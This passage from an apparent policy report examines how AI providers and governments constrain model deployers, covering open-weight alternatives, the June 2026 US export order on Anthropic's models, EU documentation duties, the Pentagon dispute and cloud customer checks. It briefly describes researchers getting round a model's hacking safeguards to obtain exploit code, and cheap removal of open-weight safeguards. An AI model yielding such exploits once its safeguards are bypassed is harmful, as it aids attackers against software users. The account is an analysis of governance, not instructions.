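Changing providers is legal and often simpler. If Anthropic is right that its competitors have no comparable ownership rule, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could buy from one of them openly. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that an Anthropic executive expected to lose some business to competitors because of the rule. Chinese companies can also use strong domestic models, such as Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM.

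Switching models takes modest technical work for a simple product. The Turkish toy company would have to connect its software to a new API, adapt its system prompt and test the bear again. If it already used a model router, it might only have to choose another model from a list. In early June 2026, Chinese models held four of the top five places on OpenRouter, a popular router, according to Traders Union, a financial news site.

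The new model may be cheaper too. Traders Union puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro at roughly one-sixtieth of Anthropic's price. In July, Tunguz, a venture investor, compared leading open-weight models with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and found a smaller difference. The median open-weight model cost about 15 per cent less and the cheapest about 90 per cent less.

Suppose the toy company spends $20,000 a year on GPT-5.2, and switching costs it $8,000 in programming and testing. With a model that is 15 per cent cheaper, it saves $3,000 a year and recovers the cost in under three years. With one that is 90 per cent cheaper, it saves $18,000 a year and recovers the cost in less than six months. In the second case, switching would have made sense even if the provider had not refused the company.

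### Running an open-weight model

A refused deployer can switch to an open-weight model, which it may be able to use without any provider's permission. The House committees examined three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, the food-delivery firm DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees said companies use such models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

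Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb runs Chinese models through a US-based service provider, so Alibaba has no Airbnb account to suspend and receives no messages from Airbnb's customers. Airbnb and DoorDash are large, lawful businesses, but a toy company or an anonymous seller of an image app could make the same arrangement.

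How good open-weight models are depends on the task. Closed models are run only by their makers or chosen partners, and researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago the best of them reached the best open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. In early 2026, the average gap on that index was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the gap in days. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures hacking ability, as does a UK AI Security Institute analysis described in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

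| Estimate | Date (2026) | Ability | How far open-weight models lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | May | General | 4 months on average since January |
| UK AI Security Institute, in Semafor | August | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | 93 days; 177 days for the best American model |

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar finding by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The gap can be wider in particular areas, such as judging photographs of half-assembled furniture, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions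 they have seen, so public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are in use.

Even a ten-month lag matters little to a toy company, because a talking toy doesn't need the best model. FoloToy's bear, Kumma, ran on GPT-4o by default. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4o was DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, which scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a combination of four tests. FoloToy therefore had a substitute of similar ability almost a year before OpenAI suspended the company.

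Running a large model still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. At half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a single AI chip. A small deployer would normally rent such a model from a hosting company, which could also set rules and refuse customers. But several companies can host the same files, so being refused by one host is much less serious than being refused by the only company that runs a closed model.

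Free use may not last either. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, new licences now require some big companies to negotiate their own terms with the Chinese developer, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered keeping the country's best models from foreign users. That would affect future versions more than files already on a deployer's servers.

### When a refusal bites

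A refusal harms a deployer most when it needs abilities that only a few models have, switching is difficult, and the other providers refuse too. The toy company meets none of these conditions. Its bear needs only an ordinary model, it could change suppliers in a few weeks, and most providers would probably accept it without asking what it makes.

A company selling software that finds security flaws may depend on the newest models, because a competitor with a better model will find flaws the company misses. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, notes that many people still pay for the most capable model, but that the cost of a task falls dramatically once an open-weight model can do it. A provider's leverage is therefore greatest over new uses and declines as open-weight models become capable of them.

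Switching can be expensive even when other models are good enough. A firm that has spent a year testing a medical product with one model may have to repeat much of that work with another. By contrast, Cursor's maker also builds on Chinese open-weight models, so OpenAI's decision to stop supplying it was unlikely to put it out of business, though Cursor's users might miss OpenAI's newest models.

Providers are most likely to refuse together when they have a common interest. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI laboratories and cloud companies, all of which could lose from such copying. Providers are not known to share similar information about toy makers.

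### What friction and delay are worth

A provider's refusal can be useful even if it can be evaded. Some deployers will give up because switching models takes effort, and others will fix their products to keep their current provider. When a dangerous capability is new, keeping it from most people for a few months may give others time to prepare.

Hacking is the clearest example. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's. The restriction gave those organisations about five months, and its benefit depended on how many flaws they repaired in that time. Anyone who had not repaired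 theirs by September faced the same danger, with less than five months' warning.

The committees conclude that it's no longer safe to assume Chinese models lag by six months in critical areas, especially hacking. Their example shows a lag of five months, only a month shorter, and Barry still found a lag of six to seven months in a wider comparison a month later. Control changes more sharply. The committees say that removing an open-weight model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. They also cite public reports that someone broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October using a tool built on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran that model on their own machines, no provider could have noticed the requests or closed the account.

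Delaying the toy company has almost no value, since adequate open-weight models already exist. A refusal could still help if the company improves its bear in response. But if the company moves to an open-weight model and doesn't replace the original provider's filters, children may end up with a worse toy than before.

Suppose a provider refuses 100 image apps that cause equal harm. If 80 close and 20 move to unfiltered open-weight models, where each becomes three times as harmful, total harm falls by 40 per cent. If 40 move instead, it rises by 20 per cent. Nobody has measured these shares, and they probably differ a lot between businesses. The case for trying a warning before a ban is stronger when a larger share would move.

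### Strict and lax providers

A provider that screens customers strictly risks losing them to one that doesn't. Anthropic was prepared to give up revenue for its ownership rule, but a smaller provider, or one with impatient investors, might not be. If enough customers leave, the strict provider's rules will cover less of the market, and it may relax them to win business back.

Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Smalley, expects companies to neglect security and safety whenever an alternative costs less at the outset. That seems too sweeping, since most deployers would never break a provider's rules and have little reason to look for a laxer one. But they do have reason to avoid slow reviews and mistaken bans, so a strict provider would lose fewer of them if it scaled its checks to risk.

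Unpredictable refusals may also drive away customers that have done nothing wrong. In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from offering two of its newest models to non-US nationals. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, suggested that this could give open models, including Chinese ones, a big boost. A foreign deployer may want a model that nobody can take away, and once it has one, no provider supervises its product.

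Governments could reduce the advantage of lax suppliers by restricting what deployers may use. The House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also recommend an *AI bill of materials*, a list of the models and other components in a product, which could help authorities find products that run on downloaded models. The American open-weight programme they recommend would reduce dependence on China, but a deployer that misused an American open-weight model would be just as hard to cut off.

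## When governments act through the provider

A government that can't enforce its rules against a toy company in Izmir may still be able to enforce them against the San Francisco company whose model the toy company uses. If it can make the provider rewrite its terms or cut off access, it can use the provider's leverage over the deployer without having to find the deployer or collect a fine from it. How well this works depends on how much power the government has over the provider. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, has by far the most, and in June 2026 it used an export control to cut off every foreign user's access to two models at once.

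### The order of 12 June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday. From then on, the company needed a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, drawing on Bloomberg's account, reports that the letter threatened the company with criminal charges.

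The requirement depended on nationality as well as location. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a *deemed export*, as Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains. A Canadian engineer therefore needed a licence whether in Chicago or Toronto, and so did Anthropic's foreign employees.

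Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It can estimate where a request comes from and has seen some customers' identity documents, but a business account doesn't show who is typing, let alone who is using a deployer's product. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

If Lutnick had limited the order to users in particular countries, Anthropic could have used the methods it already applies to unsupported regions. Those methods are easy to evade, but they would have spared most customers.

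The restrictions ended in stages.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Open to the public | A few trusted organisations |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations could return |
| 1 July | Open to the public again | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about others |

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

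### What the government was worried about

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios reports that, in the administration's view, Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

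Anthropic thought the response was disproportionate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls in an open letter dated 14 June (PYMNTS, *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*).

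Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is correct, a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have done the same work with a Chinese model that day.

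Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the department does such evaluations. Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the government knew of a danger that Anthropic's tests missed.

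### A private letter as an export control

Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, in which the Commerce Department tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department can send one without first publishing a rule, and it doesn't have to publish the letter. It has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Such a letter might name a few buyers, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

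Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

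Neither fits the order well. Fable 5's hacking abilities might well interest Russian military intelligence, and the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that this worry had a factual basis. But the regulation covers particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it to require licences for citizens of all other foreign countries as well. The risk that Russia will obtain a model is a weak reason to withhold it from a lawyer's software developer in Canada, unless the government thinks that any foreign account might be a front.

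Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June about the emerging-technology ground. They asked whether his department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies such a technology. They also asked in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether models that remained on sale had the same abilities. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter didn't need one.

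The most important objection for deployers is that using a model over the internet had not counted as an export. When the Turkish toy company sends a question to an American model, it receives text, but the model's files stay on the provider's computers. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no software code or technology is transferred. Businesses widely relied on those opinions, which were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the Bureau had none.

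The government could reply that those opinions concerned ordinary software, such as a tax program, where the valuable thing is the program itself and the user abroad never receives it. If a model can write an attack, the dangerous thing may be its answer, which does cross the border. Mayer Brown suggests a similarly narrow reading, in which the Bureau was targeting the models' offensive output and not asserting power over AI models in general. But the letter made no exception for harmless requests, such as questions about spelling, whose answers cross the border in the same way.

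If the broad reading is right, the Bureau can require a licence for any American model that foreigners use through an API. It could impose this requirement by private letter, and a deployer abroad would learn of it when its requests stopped working.

### What deployers lost

Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few deployers could have rebuilt a product around it. A toy company using an older model would have noticed nothing. Businesses whose software automatically moved to the newest model were the most exposed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace every tool that could call the two models, including through an intermediary. The law firm warned that a replacement model might need its own review, because a company may have promised its customers that it would test the product or handle their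 data in a certain way.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating both models when it lost access to them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Foreign organisations also had to wait longer than some American ones to regain access. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A French hospital group trying to repair the same vulnerabilities would have had to wait. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still working with the US government on access for its international partners.

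These customers had broken no rule and received no notice. They also had little claim against Anthropic, because its commercial terms don't promise that a service will keep running. The order was a fast and complete way to control what foreign companies do with a model, but it didn't distinguish legitimate users, such as hospitals, from spies.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June and asked the court to set the order aside. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. Legion argues that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

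Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said that Fable 5 was integral to building and operating its platform, but the model had been on sale only since the Tuesday before the shutdown. The legal argument is stronger than the factual one, but the Act makes it hard to bring because it exempts export control decisions from the usual rules for American courts' review of government agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

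The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* has become public since, so it is still unclear whether the order was lawful. A court may decide that there is nothing left to set aside. Legion's best answer would be that the department could impose such controls again. Lutnick's statement on 26 June that he might adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed supports that argument.

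### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier during the shutdown, working closely with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

The American government thus affected the product that foreign companies received. When a programmer in Nairobi has a harmless request sent to the older model, that results from a negotiation between Anthropic and the government, and the programmer has no way of knowing how much of the filter's strictness each side wanted.

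Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will notify officials of significant misuse and of new ways around the safeguards, send them its threat reports before publication, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

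The promise to report misuse partly makes up for the lack of a general reporting duty, but only for one government. If Anthropic notices that a company in Turkey is harming children in France, these promises do not commit it to telling the French government.

### What Europe makes providers tell deployers

The European Union has tried a slower method by placing general duties on every model provider that sells there. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Turkish toy company is entitled to this documentation if it sells its bear in the EU.

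The documentation must give the company a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and help it meet its own duties under the Act. It must include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of product it suits, the usage policy, the technical means of connecting to it, and the type and origin of its training data. Makers of open-weight models under free licences are mostly exempt, unless their models are among the most powerful. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

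In July 2025 the Commission published a *code of practice* that adds detail to the Act. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A provider that signed the chapter on transparency must publish a contact address for deployers and normally answer their requests for further necessary information within 14 days. The toy company could ask, for example, whether the model's safeguards become less reliable in long conversations, but it might not get a full answer because the provider can protect its trade secrets.

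This right helps a deployer that wants to make a safe product, particularly a small deployer that could never have negotiated it. It does much less about a deployer that doesn't care about safety, because the information mostly goes from the provider to the deployer, and the provider doesn't have to ask what the deployer is making or who will use it.

The European code asks providers to control their customers in a few ways. Providers that signed its copyright chapter must forbid copyright infringement in their terms, so the code now determines a clause in contracts between, for example, a Californian provider and a Turkish company. The safety and security chapter, which covers only the most powerful models, goes further and requires providers to watch for serious risks after release and make it easier for deployers and users to report serious incidents to them. It also suggests safeguards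 such as limiting API access to vetted users at first.

The chapter also sets deadlines for the serious-incident reports that these providers must send the authorities under the Act, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for some other kinds of harm. But the dangers it singles out are help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation on a large scale. A toy bear that explains sexual fetishes to a six-year-old falls well outside these categories. A provider might have to report it, but only after a child had come to serious harm.

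Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a provider can also avoid some of its European duties by clearly ruling out use of its model on the EU market, including inside other companies' products. If a deployer builds on the model and sells its product in the EU anyway, the Commission treats the deployer as the model's provider. The toy company would then have to document the training of a model it has never been able to examine. The rule gives an honest company a strong reason to respect a provider's regional limits, but it may not make an offshore company that ignores them any easier to fine.

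### Requests that are hard to refuse

Governments can sometimes get a provider to restrict access to a model just by asking. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in the same month as the letter to Anthropic, US officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. OpenAI agreed and shared the partners' names with the government, but called the arrangement a short-term step. Axios reports that OpenAI also said the government's reviews were not sustainable.

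OpenAI's position was understandable, since Anthropic had just lost two products for two weeks. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers may show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

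A request of this kind leaves a foreign deployer in a worse position than an order does. Legion could sue over the letter to Anthropic, but a company left out of the first release of GPT-5.6 had no government decision to challenge, because OpenAI had formally chosen its own customers. The company also would not know whether OpenAI or an official had considered it untrustworthy.

Smaller countries can apply pressure too, particularly if the law backs them. In 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, raised concerns with Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing open-weight models, that Australians were misusing some of these models to make sexual images of children. In November the regulator announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms to require account holders to take steps to minimise misuse of the models they uploaded, especially to produce child sexual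 exploitation material or pro-terror material.

Hugging Face was under legal pressure to make this change. Since December 2024, an Australian industry standard had required platforms that distribute models to enforce their terms when they learn of a breach. A company that fails to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, which made the Australian government's letter harder to ignore.

The case shows how a regulator can influence people abroad through a private contract. Someone in Brazil who uploads an image model to an American website must now obey a term that exists partly because of concern for Australian schoolchildren. Australia would have struggled to impose the same duty on the uploader directly. Few people had reason to object to the term, since it concerns conduct that is a crime almost everywhere. If a government used the same method against political satire, the uploader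 in Brazil would be subject to another country's censorship and might not know which country was responsible.

Hugging Face can remove a file from its website but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. eSafety also used its powers against sellers of finished products. A British company behind some widely used "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, withdrew from Australia after an official warning. Direct pressure can therefore work on an offshore deployer, at least one that authorities can identify and contact.

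### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, objected to Anthropic's rules as a customer. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons.

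On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received the label before. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Yet it also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, a contradiction Anthropic pointed out in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

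The designation rested on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) covers a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Lin found the record behind the measures "slim".

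Anthropic lost in Washington, where on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The case depended on the meaning of a few verbs in the law, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that somebody may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system in order to, among other things, deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress was thinking of hostile states and other bad actors, not an American company openly enforcing its contract.

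The majority held that the law required no bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for restricting Claude made no difference. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. The limits Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) describes a further dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way abroad.

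Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the same verbs as describing deliberate subversion by deceptive means, which is how most readers would understand "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares that concern.

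The department has a serious reason to worry that a supplier's software won't do what its officers ask in the middle of an operation. It could have dealt with that by buying another company's model, but the designation also kept Claude out of its contractors' work for the department. A foreign firm that supplies an American defence contractor with software running on Claude would have to find another model for that work, although the firm has no part in the dispute and may not need Claude for weapons or surveillance.

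Anthropic is useful as a gatekeeper because it keeps control of its model after selling access, and so can enforce its rules. If, under the majority's reasoning, that control makes a provider a security risk whenever it disagrees with the state, providers that want military contracts have a reason to give up some control or write terms that leave less to enforce. The ruling covers only what the government buys, and Anthropic can still cut off a toy company that breaks its rules. But Anthropic refused a government's demand, which few providers have done publicly, and so far the refusal has hurt it.

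Within four months, two departments of the same administration had penalised Anthropic for opposite reasons. The Pentagon objected that Claude refused too much, while the Commerce Department objected that Fable 5 could be made to do too much. Just Security notes that some people suspected in June that the government was singling out Anthropic because of the earlier dispute. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, though Anthropic received an order with a threat of prosecution rather than a request.

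On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

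## What cloud computing shows

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computers over the internet, faced most of the same problems before model providers did. Many of their customers are abroad, some buy through resellers that hide who they are, and closing an account can halt a customer's business within minutes. The US government has been trying since 2021 to make cloud companies check their foreign customers.

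The simplest service cloud companies sell is *infrastructure as a service*, meaning bare computing power and storage on which the customer installs its own software. The cloud company measures the customer's usage to bill it, but doesn't normally look at what the software is doing.

### From hackers to AI training

President Trump signed the first order on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers under false names, using them to attack American targets, and abandoning them before investigators arrived. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records about them.

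The department published its draft three years later, in January 2024. President Biden had meanwhile told it to address AI as well, so the draft would have required cloud companies to report certain AI training in addition to verifying foreign users, as Stankey (2024) explains in *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*. The identity checks would have applied to customers of any size, so a Turkish toy company renting a single server would have had to name its beneficial owners. American cloud companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers run similar checks.

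Few American proposals have come as close as this one to covering small offshore deployers, but it had a large gap. It defined infrastructure as a service partly by the customer's ability to run software it chooses. A toy company that only sends questions to somebody else's model can't do that, so the rule probably wouldn't have covered it.

No final rule is known to have followed the draft. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order behind the part on AI, but his own 2021 order remained in place.

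### Checking only the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checking far fewer customers much more thoroughly. A cloud company would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and beneficial owners, and a general description of how the customer planned to use the computing power. If a customer fitted a high-risk profile, the company would report it to the Commerce Department, which could require the company to refuse service. Warning signs would include links to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for far more computing power than developers normally use for the most advanced models.

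Only customers using enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 would face all this, and the cloud company could identify them from its invoices without reading any of their data. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips for 60 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second at a precision common in training, so the whole job could use up to 26 trillion trillion operations. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is about 20 trillion trillion, so this customer has crossed the threshold.

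A cloud company can't tell from an invoice whether a customer is training a new model or using an existing one to answer millions of people's questions. Egan and Heim suggest that the type of chips and the way they are networked could help to distinguish the two. Inspecting the customer's data may not be possible, because some cloud companies sell *confidential computing*, which technically prevents them from seeing it.

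A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have prohibited Chinese companies from using restricted chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, partly because Chinese customers would turn to suppliers in China or other countries. They also thought cloud access was easier to control than hardware, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, Heim and Egan add that a cloud company's ordinary billing already measures how much each customer uses.

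A customer could split a large job among several cloud companies so that each saw only a small part. A similar practice in banking is called *structuring*. US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people divided their money between accounts and days to avoid the reports, and Congress later made that a crime. Cloud companies could detect split jobs by sharing information, but competition law may restrict such sharing.

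Banking also shows that companies may neglect checks that the government doesn't enforce. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks obeyed them. Reports rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Model providers face no such fines for careless sign-up checks. Egan and Heim also cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, nearly 180 times the 2024 budget of the Treasury unit that receives their reports. A government that leaves checking to companies moves most of the cost to them, but it still has to pay for enforcement.

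### A licence for rented chips

US law stopped Chinese companies from buying some Nvidia chips, but by 2026 they were legally renting those chips in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, and that by August the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was mapping it.

Nvidia acted before the government did. In early November it reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 per cent of their revenue had to come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*; Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). This is private regulation from one step further up the supply chain, with a chip maker trying to influence whom its customers serve. The quota is also crude, because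 if all customers pay the same price, an operator with 10,000 chips can still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies.

The government's rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will give significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including Iran, North Korea and Sudan (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Bureau will consider applications case by case. It exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

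Unlike the Bureau's private letter to Anthropic in June, this rule is published, so anyone can read it and object to it, although it became binding before the public could comment. According to the Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule.

### What the threshold means in chips

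Computing power is "significant" above 12,000,000 units of aggregate *total processing performance*, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H200 is a useful comparison because the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names it as the reference for the chips that the US may license for China itself. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds for the H200 and the newer B200 without a shortcut that lets both chips skip some calculations.

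| | H200 | B200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trillions of operations a second, 8-bit numbers | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| TPP (speed × 8) | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| 12,000,000 ÷ TPP | 757.96 | 333.33 |
| Most chips allowed without a licence | 757 | 333 |

The Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which was never enforced, set a higher limit for small buyers. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts its exemption for small orders at 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H200s. The two limits count different things, though, since the Biden rule's limit applied to chips shipped in a year and the other applies to chips in use for certain customers.

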